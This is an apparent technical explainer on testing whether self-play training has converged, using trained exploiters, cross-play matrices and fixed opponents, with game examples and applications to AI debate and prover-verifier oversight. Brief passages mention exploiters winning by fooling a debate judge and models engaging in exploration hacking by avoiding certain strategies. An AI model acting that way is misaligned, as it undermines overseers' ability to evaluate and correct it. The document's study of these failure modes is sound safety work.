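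Timbers and colleagues also compared the two approximations in a version of Texas hold'em with a restricted set of bets and about 4.4 × 10¹³ information sets. The opponents were simple enough to have a known best-response value, given here in big blinds (the game's standard forced bet) per game:

| Opponent | Exact value | Local best response | Search plus learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
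| Always calls | 2.33 | 2.31 | 1.61 |
| Moves at random | 8.80 | 5.69 | 8.71 |

Local best response finds nearly all the value against the opponent that always calls, because its built-in assumption holds exactly in that case. It misses about a third of the value against random play, where the exploiter has to plan several moves ahead. The learned exploiter shows the opposite pattern. Neither method reliably gives the tighter bound, and a developer who ran only one would badly underestimate how exploitable one of these opponents is.

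Their hardest test was against their own trained version of AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by self-play. In chess, the exploiter learned to beat the checkpoint from 50,000 training batches but none from 100,000 batches or later. The agent was still far from perfect, since it could beat the chess engine Stockfish at level 5 but at no stronger setting, even though a developer might read the exploiter's failure as convergence. Timbers and colleagues believe the exploiter failed because it never won a game at the start and so had no signal to learn from.

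In Go, the frozen agent was much stronger. Even without search, its network won every game against two established Go programs. The exploiter still learned to beat it reliably. It avoided passing until the board was almost full, and the agent then passed, ending the game, while its network confidently predicted a win. AlphaZero had lost under the computer scoring rules, although human players would have removed the dead stones and counted a win for it. The researchers' best guess is that the agent had met such boards only early in self-play and had forgotten that they score as losses. More search per move made the exploit take longer to find but didn't prevent it. Trained adversaries have since beaten stronger Go programs too.

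The exploit in Go depends on the scoring rule, and an exploit in debate can similarly depend on the judge. An exploiter trained against a frozen debater is rewarded for winning the judge's votes, so it may win by fooling the judge without exposing any flaw in the debater's arguments. The debater is not playing an equilibrium strategy whether the exploiter wins this way or by exposing a real flaw, but the developer should read the winning debates to find out whether to fix the debater or the judge.

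The method takes a lot of compute. A run against AlphaZero used 64 of Google's TPU chips to play games and 4 to train, for a day. In Leduc poker, the learned estimate took 150 seconds, 5 million times as long as the exact calculation, so Timbers and colleagues recommend calculating exactly wherever that is feasible. Their search also needs a complete list of the hidden states the opponent might be in, with exact probabilities. If the opponent were a language model with private reasoning, there would be far too many possible hidden states to list.

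### Exploiters in recent work

Several recent projects drop the search and train an ordinary reinforcement learning agent as the exploiter. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) did this for Solly, an agent trained by self-play on a reduced form of Liar's Poker. In this game, players bid on how often a digit appears across everyone's hidden hands. The researchers froze checkpoints from different stages of Solly's training and trained exploiters against each one for a million steps, with a separate exploiter for each seat. The exploiters used DQN, which learns to predict the payoff of every available move.

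In the three-player game, where each exploiter faced two copies of Solly, the exploiters averaged about 1.0 per round against a checkpoint from 10,000 training steps and about 0.25 against more advanced checkpoints. A player who won every round with a successful bid would average 2. Self-play scores would not reveal any of this, because three copies of Solly always average 0 over the three seats.

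The drop from 1.0 to 0.25 suggests that Solly moved towards an equilibrium, but the remaining 0.25 shows that it did not reach one. The true gap could be larger, because Solly's later weaknesses may be too subtle for this kind of exploiter to find. In the two-player game, an exploiter beat Solly in 56 per cent of 1,000 hands. Elite human players won 52 per cent of their hands, but they played only 100, too few to distinguish the result from an even match.

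The thesis by Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, reports a harsher result from the fighting game Street Fighter II. It compares five ways of training two players against each other. In independent training, each player learns only against the other's current version. This method ran for about 50 million steps, until its Elo ratings (scores based on wins and losses) stopped rising. Methods that keep a population of past opponents ran for much longer. Ding then froze the highest-rated policies from each method and used PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, to train an exploiter against each until the exploiter converged.

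The exploiters eventually beat the policies of every method, winning 88 to 100 per cent of games on average, where 50 per cent would mean that the exploiter had found no weakness. The ratings for independent training had levelled off, but exploiters still won 96 per cent of games on one side of the screen and 91 per cent on the other. League training, a population method, produced the highest-rated agents, but they lost 94 per cent of games on both sides. Ding concludes that two-player training gives some protection, because exploiters beat a policy trained only against the game's built-in opponent 99 per cent of the time. The protection is slight, and most differences between methods are within the variation between repeated runs. Win rates this high show that none of the methods converged, but they are of little use for ranking the methods.

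Li, Wang and Jin (2026) test *Mean-Field Diffuser*, their method for controlling populations of up to 10,000 agents, by estimating how much one agent could gain by deviating while all the others keep the shared policy. They train three exploiters from different starting points, each on 50,000 simulated runs. Two use reinforcement learning (PPO and REINFORCE), and the third picks whichever action looks best one step ahead. The estimate is the highest of the three scores, because each score is a lower bound on the possible gain and the highest is the tightest.

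The exploiters scored similarly, with PPO and the one-step method each reaching at least 97 per cent of REINFORCE's score in two of the three test environments and at least 94 per cent in the third, a simulated battle. With 10,000 agents, the estimated exploitability was under 0.02 in the first two environments and under 0.05 in the battle. These values are fractions of a theoretical ceiling, calculated by multiplying the largest possible reward per step by the number of steps and dividing by one minus the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.99, this ceiling would be a hundred times what an agent could collect, so a small fraction of it can still be a sizeable gain.

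### When no exploiter succeeds

Finding no gain from trained exploiters is evidence that training has converged only to the extent that the exploiters trained for long enough, explored enough to find a winning strategy if one existed, and used a kind of model that could carry out that strategy.

Write $g$ for the true gain from a best response and $\hat g$ for the gain the exploiter achieved. Let $g_C$ be the largest gain within reach of any policy that the exploiter's class can represent, and $g_E$ the gain that the exploiter's training would reach if it ran indefinitely. Then

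$$g - \hat g = (g - g_C) + (g_C - g_E) + (g_E - \hat g).$$

The terms on the right are the shortfalls due to class, exploration and budget. None of them is negative if the developer keeps the best exploiter found so far. The failure of every exploiter implies a small $g$ only if all three terms are small.

In the earlier debate example, Bob wins 50 per cent against a fixed Alice by pointing out small slips, and could win 70 per cent by recomputing every answer. Suppose a model that could run code would win 80 per cent. A new exploiter reaches 45 per cent before its budget runs out, and with more training would reach 50 per cent by Bob's method. It loses 10 points because its model class can't run code, 20 because exploration doesn't find the recomputing strategy, and 5 because its training budget is too small. Longer training would recover only the last 5 points. The exploiter would then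 match Bob, and the developer would measure a gain of 0 when the true gain is 30 points.

**Budget.** The exploiter in this example did worse than Bob already does, so it cannot be a best response. Holeček and Lisý flag any estimate where the exploiter did worse than the policy it was meant to improve on. They train their exploiters for 3,000 steps, a tenth as many as their longest-trained policies, reasoning that beating a fixed opponent is much easier than finding an equilibrium. They caution that such estimates are comparable only at the same training budget.

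Claiming convergence takes more evidence than comparing methods at one budget. A developer should plot the exploiter's gain against its training steps and repeat the test at several budgets. If the gain goes from 0.10 to 0.17 to 0.21 as the budget triples each time, 0.21 is not the maximum. Li and colleagues checked that their exploiters' scores changed by less than 1 per cent over the last 50 training iterations. A flat curve rules out only slow, steady improvement. The exploiter may be stuck, as Bob was, or may never have won a game, like the chess exploiter.

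**Exploration.** Estimates of exploitability can depend heavily on the exploiter's random seed. In two larger games, a 13-card bidding game called Goofspiel and a small version of Battleship, Holeček and Lisý trained ten PPO exploiters for each seat and took the highest score. For one Battleship policy, the estimated NashConv was 0.817 using the maximum over seeds and 0.612 using the average. Training only one exploiter per seat would therefore have given an estimate 25 per cent lower on average.

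The extra seeds can help a lot when success is rare. If each run has a 30 per cent chance of finding a weakness, ten independent runs all miss it with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent. But runs that share an algorithm and starting weights are not independent. If every exploiter begins as a copy of Bob, all ten may settle on the same strategy of pointing out slips. This is a serious concern for exploration hacking, because exploiters copied from a model that avoids certain strategies may avoid them too. Some exploiters should start from a different model, or from one that has been shown examples of other strategies.

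Researchers can also make the reward more informative. Ding found that agents could not learn well from wins and losses alone, and added a training reward for damage dealt during the fight. In a debate, the share of a judge's votes serves a similar purpose, since an exploiter that goes from zero votes out of eight to two gets a higher reward even though it still loses.

Dewey and colleagues tested whether their exploiters' networks were too small by making the hidden layers four times as large. The score against Solly did not improve, which they took as confirmation that size was not the limit. This is good evidence about size, but weak evidence about what a different algorithm, or an exploiter that searches ahead, might have found. The agreement between Li and colleagues' exploiters is limited in the same way, because methods that learn from similar data can miss the same weaknesses.

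A better test also uses different kinds of exploiters. Ding had people play against the frozen Street Fighter agents and found that a defensive posture with well-timed low kicks beat the agents rather consistently. For a debater, the developer could give the exploiter a longer word limit, more reasoning time or a calculator. Each addition should leave the exploiter's score equal or higher, so a lower score suggests a failure in its training.

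### Planted weaknesses

Opponents with known weaknesses, such as the simple poker players that Timbers and colleagues used, test all three assumptions at once. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), which trains poker agents to take advantage of poor play, uses a set of deliberately flawed opponents in Leduc poker and the even smaller Kuhn poker. For each opponent, it reports the exact score of a best response and the fraction of that score the agent achieves. The fraction makes results comparable across opponents, even when one is far more exploitable than another.

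A developer can't compute exactly how often the best possible exploiter would beat a language model, but can test an exploiter on a model with a known flaw. For example, a copy of Alice could be trained to concede whenever Bob cites a particular theorem, whether or not it applies. An exploiter that works should soon win nearly every debate against this copy. If it doesn't, its failure against the real Alice is little evidence that Alice is hard to exploit.

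Suppose a developer plants ten different flaws and the exploiters find four. If they find real flaws at the same rate, a checkpoint with a real flaw has a 60 per cent chance of passing the test. A developer who initially put the chance of a real flaw at 50 per cent should lower it after a pass only to 0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5) = 37.5 per cent. If the exploiters had found nine of the ten, the estimate would drop to about 9 per cent. Planted flaws are probably easier to find than natural ones, since somebody had to think of them, so the estimate should fall by less than these figures suggest.

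### Testing more than one checkpoint

Even a sound exploitability test covers only one frozen checkpoint, and convergence also requires the exploiter's gains to stay small as training continues. Reusing an old exploiter on later checkpoints would save compute but could miss new weaknesses. Martin and Sandholm point out that a small change in one player's strategy can completely change the best response to it.

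Suppose a checkpoint plays rock with probability 0.4 and paper and scissors with probability 0.3 each. Its exploiter learns to play paper and earns 0.1 per game on average. The next checkpoint plays paper with probability 0.4 and the other two moves with 0.3 each. The old exploiter now earns 0, which looks like convergence, but a fresh one would learn to play scissors and earn 0.1 again.

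## Cross-play matrices between training checkpoints

A cross-play matrix records the results of playing checkpoints from a training run against each other. It can reveal cycling and forgetting that a self-play score doesn't show. Unlike a fresh exploiter, which needs its own training run, earlier checkpoints can serve as opponents without further training.

### Building the matrix

The developer saves checkpoints during training, numbers them in order and has every pair play n games. The entry in row i and column j is the share of games that checkpoint i wins against checkpoint j, with a draw counting as half a win. If both players have the same role, as in rock-paper-scissors, the entry in row j and column i is one minus this share, and the diagonal is 50 per cent. In that case, k checkpoints need k(k − 1)/2 pairings, which is 45 for ten checkpoints and 4,950 for a hundred. The number of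 games therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of checkpoints.

Each entry is only an estimate. If the true win rate is p, its standard error over n independent games is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \;\le\; \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}},$$

and the two sides are equal for an even match.

| Games per pairing | Standard error | Win rate two standard errors above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.1 points | 68% |
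| 100 | 5 points | 60% |
| 400 | 2.5 points | 55% |
| 2,500 | 1 point | 52% |

The formula assumes that the matches are independent. In debate, 400 matches on 100 questions, each used four times, give less information than 400 matches on different questions, because a question may favour the same checkpoint every time it is used.

The spacing of the checkpoints matters too. If a developer saved the rock-paper-scissors learner at every third stage, every checkpoint would play rock and every pairing would be a tie, as if training had stopped. Saving at irregular intervals makes this unlikely.

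### What progress, cycling and forgetting look like

In each row, the entries to the left of the diagonal are results against earlier checkpoints, and those to the right are results against later ones. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* describes the ideal as a matrix with win rates above 50 per cent everywhere below the diagonal and under 50 per cent everywhere above it. A quick way to read a large matrix is to average all the pairings that are the same distance apart in training. Four invented runs would give these averages for the later checkpoint:

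| Run | 1 checkpoint back | 2 back | 3 back | 4 back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | 60% | 69% | 77% | 84% |
| Cycling (the rock-paper-scissors loop) | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Forgetting | 60% | 65% | 45% | 30% |
| No change in strength | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If training makes steady progress, the newer checkpoint's win rate rises with distance from the diagonal. A cycle produces stripes of wins and losses parallel to the diagonal, and the distance at which the pattern repeats is the length of the cycle. Forgetting produces a block of losses in the corner farthest from the diagonal, where the newest checkpoints play the oldest. A model that forgets may just have lost its defence against opponents it no longer plays, without returning to an old strategy.

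Each of these patterns can appear in a run that has not converged. In the invented debate game where the longer argument always wins, each checkpoint of the drifting run beats every earlier one, which looks like steady progress although the run has not converged. The converged run and the stalled run both have win rates of 50 per cent between all checkpoints, so their matrices look the same.

*A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms* includes measured cross-play matrices for a repeated rock-paper-scissors game, which lasts ten rounds and lets players remember only the last three. For each training scheme, the researchers saved 100 checkpoints, one after every policy update, and played 30 games per pairing. Under plain self-play, checkpoints usually beat their immediate predecessors, but nearly all of them alternate between winning and losing against more distant checkpoints. Training against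 the learner's full history produced a matrix close to the ideal.

Two other schemes produced forgetting. In one, the learner trained only against the newer half of its history, and its losses began with the checkpoints just older than that half. Its win rates were also closer to 0 or 100 per cent, which the paper attributes to overfitting to a smaller set of opponents. The other scheme, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), trains each new policy against a weighted mixture of its predecessors. After the 37th checkpoint, its policies lost to checkpoints 20 to 26, and the losses grew as training went on.

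With 30 games per pairing, a single entry in these matrices is weak evidence. If all 100 checkpoints were equally strong, one side would still win at least two-thirds of its games by chance in about 490 of the 4,950 pairings. A large block of losses is much better evidence, and the PSRO block covers 63 later checkpoints against 7 earlier ones, or 441 pairings and more than 13,000 games. The matrices come from one run per scheme, although the paper describes them as representative of many.

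### Splitting a matrix into ratings and cycles

A matrix can also be reduced to numbers. The first step is to turn each win rate p into a margin, 2p − 1, so that a win rate of 70 per cent becomes 0.4 and an even match becomes 0. The matrix M of margins is then antisymmetric, meaning that $M_{ij} = -M_{ji}$. The proof by Balduzzi and colleagues that such games have a transitive and a cyclic part also gives a recipe for separating the two in any such table. Each checkpoint's rating is its average margin over all k checkpoints, including the 0 against itself, and whatever the ratings don't explain is the cyclic part C:

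$$r_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j} M_{ij}, \qquad M_{ij} = (r_i - r_j) + C_{ij}.$$

The ratings sum to zero because every margin appears in the table once with each sign. The rating part of row i therefore sums to $k r_i$, which is also the sum of row i in M. So every row of C sums to zero, as in a purely cyclic game, and so does every column because C is antisymmetric.

This also makes the sizes of the two parts add up. When the developer squares the entries of M, the cross term is

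$$\sum_{i,j}(r_i - r_j)\,C_{ij} = \sum_i r_i \sum_j C_{ij} - \sum_j r_j \sum_i C_{ij} = 0,$$

so the sum of squares in M equals the sum for the rating part plus the sum for the cyclic part. The cyclic share of the total says how much of the pattern no ranking can explain.

Suppose checkpoint 2 beats checkpoint 1 by a margin of 0.4, checkpoint 3 beats checkpoint 2 by 0.4, and checkpoint 3 beats checkpoint 1 by 0.2. The ratings are

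- checkpoint 1: (0 − 0.4 − 0.2)/3 = −0.2
- checkpoint 2: (0.4 + 0 − 0.4)/3 = 0
- checkpoint 3: (0.2 + 0.4 + 0)/3 = 0.2

and the margins split like this:

| Pairing | Margin | Rating part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 over 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 over 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 over 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Sum of squares | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.12 |

A third of the squared size is cyclic, even though every later checkpoint beats every earlier one. In the cyclic part, checkpoint 2 beats 1, 3 beats 2 and 1 beats 3, each by 0.2, as in rock-paper-scissors. The ratings predict that checkpoint 3 should beat checkpoint 1 by more than it beats checkpoint 2, but its margin over checkpoint 1 is smaller. Either some of what the model learned after checkpoint 2 works only against checkpoint 2, or the model has lost part of its defence against checkpoint 1. If this continues, a later checkpoint could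 start losing to checkpoint 1, so the cyclic share can serve as an early warning.

Margins can overstate the cyclic share when some matches are very one-sided. Suppose three checkpoints follow the Elo model, which rates each player's strength with one number and so cannot represent cycles. If 2 beats 1 in 90 per cent of games and 3 beats 2 in 90 per cent, the model predicts that 3 beats 1 in 98.8 per cent. The margins are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.976, and the recipe gives a cyclic share of about 6 per cent only because a margin cannot exceed 1. Balduzzi and colleagues also allow the logarithm of the odds of winning in place of the margin. On this scale the Elo example has a cyclic share of zero, while the example in the table still has about 35 per cent. However, the logarithm is infinite if one side wins every game.

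Noise is a bigger problem, because random errors rarely fit a ranking. The ratings of k checkpoints have only k − 1 free values to fit k(k − 1)/2 margins, and noise spreads evenly over all of them. If every checkpoint were equally strong, on average (k − 2)/k of the sum of squared margins would therefore look cyclic, which is a third for 3 checkpoints, 80 per cent for 10 and 98 per cent for 100. A developer can compare the measured cyclic part with the amount that noise would produce. For near-even matches with n games per pairing, noise adds about 1/n to the square of each margin, and so about (k − 1)(k − 2)/(2n) to the cyclic sum of squares, counting each pairing once. In the three-checkpoint example, noise would add about 0.033 with 30 games per pairing, compared with a measured 0.12. Noise alone would produce a cyclic part that large roughly one time in twenty, or less than one time in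 a thousand with 100 games per pairing.

### Counting loops and mixing checkpoints

A cruder measure counts rock-paper-scissors triples, sets of three checkpoints in which each beats one of the others and loses to the other. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, count them by writing a 1 wherever the row player has a positive margin and a 0 elsewhere. If A is this table, the i-th diagonal entry of A³ is the number of triples that include player i, so the total is the sum of the diagonal divided by three.

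They count loops of three because finding the longest loop is NP-hard. This loses very little if no pairing is an exact tie. Suppose checkpoint 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, 3 beats 4 and 4 beats 1. If 3 beats 1, then 1, 2 and 3 form a loop of three, and if 1 beats 3, then 1, 3 and 4 do. Repeating this argument reduces any longer loop to a loop of three.

The number of triples that form loops doesn't depend on the size of each margin, so it is zero in the example with ratings of −0.2, 0 and 0.2. Noise can also create loops. Among three equally strong players, the three results can point in eight equally likely combinations of directions, two of which are loops. Noise alone would therefore turn a quarter of all triples into loops on average, or 30 out of 120 for ten equal checkpoints. To reduce this effect, a developer could count only loops in which all three win rates are at least two standard errors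 above 50 per cent.

Another way to summarise the matrix is to treat it as a game in which each player picks a checkpoint to play for them. An equilibrium of this game, the Nash mixture, weights the checkpoints so that the mixture at least ties with each of them. If the newest checkpoint beats all the others, it gets all the weight. In the rock-paper-scissors loop, the weight splits evenly three ways.

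In *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms*, the largest weights under full-history training were consistently on the latest policies. Under plain self-play, many checkpoints from across the run shared the highest weight, about 3 per cent each. For PSRO, the 34th of 100 checkpoints had the most weight, but according to the paper this doesn't mean the 66 later ones were weaker. The weights depend on which checkpoints are in the table. The 92nd checkpoint had the most weight, around 3 per cent, when the researchers left out later checkpoints, but only about 1 per cent in the full table.

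The same paper compares whole runs by letting each side choose among the checkpoints of a different run. To the researchers' surprise, plain self-play did at least as well on this measure as the other schemes, including full-history training. They attribute this to plain self-play passing through rock, paper and scissors early on, since a player can mix almost any strategy in the game from those three.

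### The disc game

Balduzzi and colleagues use the disc game as a simple example of a purely cyclic game that neural-network-style training can play. Each agent is a point in a disc, and agent v = (v₁, v₂) scores

$$v_1 w_2 - v_2 w_1$$

against agent w. This equals the two agents' distances from the centre multiplied together, times the sine of the anticlockwise angle from v to w. An agent therefore beats every agent less than half a turn anticlockwise from it and loses to every agent less than half a turn clockwise. Three agents at equal angles form a rock-paper-scissors loop. An agent at the centre ties with everyone, which makes the centre the equilibrium.

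Suppose an agent trains against a frozen copy of itself by following the slope of its score. At v, this slope is (v₂, −v₁), a quarter-turn clockwise from v, so each step moves the agent around the disc and slightly outwards, like the players in the xy game. With a step size of 0.1, it turns 5.7 degrees per step, so a full circle takes 63 steps. It keeps circling after it reaches the edge.

Every checkpoint in this run beats the 31 before it and loses to those between 32 and 63 steps back. A developer who saved every step but matched each checkpoint only with the previous ten would see only wins, with margins that grow with distance. These results would look like steady progress even though the agent is cycling. Matching each checkpoint with a few neighbours makes the number of pairings grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints instead of its square, but it misses any cycle much longer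 than the range of distances tested. It is safer to use some of the pairings to test randomly chosen distances, including some with the earliest checkpoints.

Any antisymmetric matrix is a sum of disc games of different strengths, which can be found with the Schur decomposition. Plotting the checkpoints in the strongest of these discs gives a picture of the run. Balduzzi and colleagues show that a population whose results follow from ratings alone falls on a straight line, while a purely cyclic population forms something close to a circle.

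### Real games are most cyclic at middling skill

How much cycling to expect depends on the game and on how good the players are. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) studied nine games that people play, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, Go on a tiny board and StarCraft II. For most of the games, they sampled about 1,000 agents each from search programs, varying how far ahead the programs looked and their random seeds, and including some that tried to lose. Then they played the agents against each other.

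"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" measures cycling at each level of skill by sorting agents into clusters. The first cluster is the set of agents with positive weight in the Nash mixture over all the agents. The next cluster is found the same way among the remaining agents, and this repeats until none remain. Each cluster at least ties with the later ones as a group, so the order of the clusters measures skill, and the size of a cluster shows how many styles counter one another at that level. The clusters were small among the weakest and strongest agents and largest in between, so a plot of cluster size against skill resembles a spinning top.

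They explain the shape by arguing that a game offers few ways to play extremely well or to lose to everybody, but many mediocre styles with their own strengths and weaknesses. Not every game has this shape. In Blotto, where two players divide a budget over several battlefields, the clusters keep growing towards the top.

They also prove that very long cycles exist in games where players can exchange information before the result is settled. Strategies can identify themselves through their early moves, then deliberately win or lose according to a prearranged table, which may contain any loop. For Go, this gives a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. A debate seems to meet the condition too, since both sides can exchange plenty of text before one concedes. Such strategies are weak and training is unlikely to find them, so the theorem doesn't imply that a training run will produce these cycles.

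The spinning-top evidence is limited for anyone training neural networks, because the agents were mostly search programs and only the StarCraft agents, from the AlphaStar League, came from a training process. *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020) points out that Czarnecki and colleagues also class a noisy Elo game as a spinning top, although an Elo game without noise contains no cycles. It finds that the number of cyclic relations is strongly correlated with strength in the AlphaStar League and this noisy Elo game, unlike in games such as Hex. Some of the apparent cycling among trained agents could therefore be noise.

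Human games have a similar shape. Sanjaya and colleagues grouped players from over a billion online chess games into rating bands and built a matrix of the bands' average results. Both the cluster sizes and the number of triples peaked at ratings between about 1300 and 1700, which is also where most players are. Where two bands had no games between them, the researchers used the Elo prediction instead. Elo predictions cannot form a cycle, so the sparsely populated extremes may look more orderly than they are.

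The closest evidence to a training run comes from Xiangqi, or Chinese chess. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *JiangJun*, found most triples among human players with average win rates between 40 and 60 per cent. They also played three successive checkpoints of an AlphaZero-style program against each other, at least 100 games per pairing. They call the checkpoints black, red and blue:

- black beat red with probability 0.62
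- red beat blue with probability 0.54
- the last pairing ended 0.63 to 0.37

The last result in the text is red beating black, which contradicts the first result. Blue must have beaten black for the results to form the cycle the text describes.

Read this way, the margins are 0.24, 0.08 and 0.26, and about 85 per cent of the sum of their squares is cyclic. The margins add up to 0.58 around the loop, but they would add up to 0 if ratings alone explained the results. With 100 games per pairing, 0.58 is more than three standard errors from zero, so the cyclic part is probably real. The loop is less certain, because it exists only if red really beats blue, and two equal players would produce a score of at least 54 out of 100 about a quarter of the time. If red's true win rate is 0.54, the researchers would need about 625 games between the two for that rate to be two standard errors above an even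 match.

If debate resembles these games, cycles are most likely in the middle of training, when the models have several workable styles but no dominant one. An orderly matrix over the first few checkpoints is not evidence about whether cycles will appear later, because each of those models is beating a nearly untrained one.

### Games with two roles

In many oversight games the two players do different jobs. If the rows are Alice checkpoints, the columns are Bob checkpoints and the entries are Alice's win rates, the matrix is not antisymmetric. This is because row 2, column 1 (the second Alice against the first Bob) and row 1, column 2 (the first Alice against the second Bob) involve different policies. The diagonal need not be 50 per cent, because the rules may favour one role. Balduzzi and colleagues exclude GANs from their framework because the two networks also do different jobs, so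 putting the weights of one into the other would be meaningless.

If one model plays both roles, as in the debates of Kenton and colleagues, the repair is to let each checkpoint play both. Czarnecki and colleagues do this for turn-based games, and Sanjaya and colleagues do the same with the white and black pieces in chess. Let $u(A_i, B_j)$ be the win rate of checkpoint i as Alice against checkpoint j as Bob. Checkpoint i's combined score against checkpoint j is

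$$S_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,u(A_i, B_j) + 1 - u(A_j, B_i)\,\right].$$

Because $S_{ij} + S_{ji} = 1$, the margins $2S_{ij} - 1$ are antisymmetric and all the earlier tools apply.

Suppose Alice has an advantage and the win rates are:

| Alice's win rate | Bob 1 | Bob 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice 1** | 60% | 50% |
| **Alice 2** | 70% | 60% |

Checkpoint 2 wins 70 per cent as Alice against checkpoint 1's Bob and 50 per cent as Bob against checkpoint 1's Alice, for a combined score of 60 per cent. Checkpoint 1 scores 50 and 30 per cent, for a combined 40. Averaging the two roles cancels out the advantage of playing Alice, but it can also hide a weakness in one role. If checkpoint 2 won 80 per cent as Alice and 40 per cent as Bob, its combined score would still be 60, so developers should also keep the table of separate results for each role.

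For two separate models, such as a sneaky prover and a verifier, the developer can treat a prover and a verifier together as one checkpoint. Each pair's prover then faces the other pair's verifier. This can also hide cycles. Suppose Alice wins when two coins match, as in matching pennies, and both players change from heads to tails during training:

| Alice's win rate | Bob 1 (heads) | Bob 2 (tails) |
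|---|---|---|
| **Alice 1 (heads)** | 100% | 0% |
| **Alice 2 (tails)** | 0% | 100% |

If the developer saves only the pairs (Alice 1, Bob 1) and (Alice 2, Bob 2), each pair loses as Alice and wins as Bob, so the combined score is 50 per cent and nothing seems to be changing. Adding the two mixed pairs reveals a loop. (Alice 1, Bob 2) always beats (Alice 1, Bob 1), (Alice 2, Bob 2) beats (Alice 1, Bob 2), (Alice 2, Bob 1) beats (Alice 2, Bob 2), and (Alice 1, Bob 1) beats (Alice 2, Bob 1). Counting cyclic triples would still miss this loop, because the other pairings are exact ties. When the two models train in turn, saving a checkpoint after each player's update captures the mixed pairs.

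The loop is also visible in the table of win rates. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (Marris, Gemp and Piliouras, 2023) sorts all two-player, two-strategy games into 15 classes by their best responses and puts matching pennies in a class called Cycle. A developer can look for this pattern in any two rows and two columns of a larger table. It occurs when both entries on one diagonal of the 2×2 square are higher than both entries on the other. Noise often produces it, because four random numbers form the pattern a third of the time.

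Swapping roles does not make a game zero-sum. When a helpful prover and a verifier both gain from an accepted correct solution, the difference between their scores has no clear meaning. It is better to tabulate how often each verifier checkpoint accepts correct solutions from each prover checkpoint. Low rates off the diagonal would suggest that the prover and verifier have changed their notation together.

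### Strategies that are not in the table

Earlier checkpoints can serve as exploiters without further training. Suppose checkpoint 12 wins 65 per cent of its games against the final checkpoint. In a symmetric game, where the value is a 50 per cent win rate, the final checkpoint's exploitability is then at least 15 percentage points. For the rock-paper-scissors learner this bound is exact, because its earlier checkpoints include the best response to every move.

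The lowest entry in the final row is partly due to luck, like the best of several exploiter scores, and needs a retest in new games. If the final checkpoint were equal in strength to all 99 of its predecessors and played 30 games against each, its worst score would typically be around 27 per cent.

A final checkpoint that beats or ties all its predecessors may still lose to a strategy that no checkpoint has used. For example, the stalled debaters tie every match at 300 words, but the matrix doesn't include a debater that writes 301. Missing strategies can also hide a cycle, as when the rock-paper-scissors learner's record included only rock and paper. Playing more games per pairing doesn't help, because the problem comes from the choice of players, not from sampling error.

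Adding players from outside the run to the matrix helps, because checkpoints from other random seeds may have found different strategies. A newly trained exploiter can also be added as a row. Li, Xiong and colleagues went beyond checkpoint matches by training AlphaZero-style exploiters, which won 25.53 per cent of games against their standard AlphaZero program and 8.41 per cent against JiangJun, which trains against a mixture of past policies. These figures don't establish convergence. In a symmetric game, a best response scores at least 50 per cent when draws count as half, because it can always copy its opponent's strategy. A win rate of 8.41 per cent therefore means either that most games were draws or that the exploiter fell well short of a best response.

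## Win rates against fixed opponents

A developer can also test a training run against a fixed opponent, which is a player from outside the run whose weights never change, such as an older model or somebody else's program. The developer plays each checkpoint against it and plots the win rate. This is the most common evidence of progress because it avoids the main flaw of the self-play score. Because the opponent stays the same, a rise in win rate larger than chance must come from a change in the learner.

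Fixed opponents also make it possible to compare separately trained models. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared eleven small networks for Go on a 9×9 board. Each network played 2,000 games against the same four frozen versions of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The standard design won 54.6 per cent of its games and the best new design won 60.8 per cent. The gap is about four standard errors, so the new design almost certainly scores higher against those four opponents.

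### What a rise shows

A fixed opponent that beats a checkpoint puts a lower bound on its exploitability, just as an earlier checkpoint does in a cross-play matrix. If checkpoint t has a win rate of s(t) against the opponent in a symmetric game, then

$$\text{exploitability of checkpoint } t \;\ge\; 50\% - s(t).$$

If the checkpoint wins 80 per cent of its games against a fixed opponent, the lower bound on its exploitability is −30 percentage points, which is uninformative because exploitability is never negative. The result shows only that the opponent is exploitable by at least 30 points.

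A rising win rate against a fixed opponent shows that the learner is getting better against that opponent, but it may be getting worse against others. A rock-paper-scissors learner that starts at the even mix and trains against always-rock will learn to always play paper. Its win rate against always-rock rises from 50 to 100 per cent, while its exploitability rises from 0 to 50 points, the maximum.

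A stronger reference player is not always more useful. In rock-paper-scissors, every strategy scores 50 per cent against the even mix, so the learner that switches to the best response at each stage would have a constant score against it. The learner's score against its first checkpoint, always-rock, rises and falls with each cycle, which makes the cycling obvious.

### Averages, worst cases and held-out opponents

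Most developers use a pool of fixed opponents and report the average. Consider a pool that is 80 per cent always-rock and 20 per cent always-scissors. Always playing paper wins 80 per cent of matches and loses every match to scissors. The other strategies score as follows:

| Strategy | Against rock | Against scissors | Pool average | Worst in the pool | Worst against anyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
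| Always paper | 100% | 0% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Always rock | 50% | 100% | 60% | 50% | 0% |
| Even mix | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always scissors | 0% | 50% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Always-paper has the highest average, while the even mix, the only strategy that nobody can exploit, ranks third. If the pool were 20 per cent rock and 80 per cent scissors, always-rock would rank first with 90 per cent and always-paper last with 20 per cent, even though the strategies themselves would be the same.

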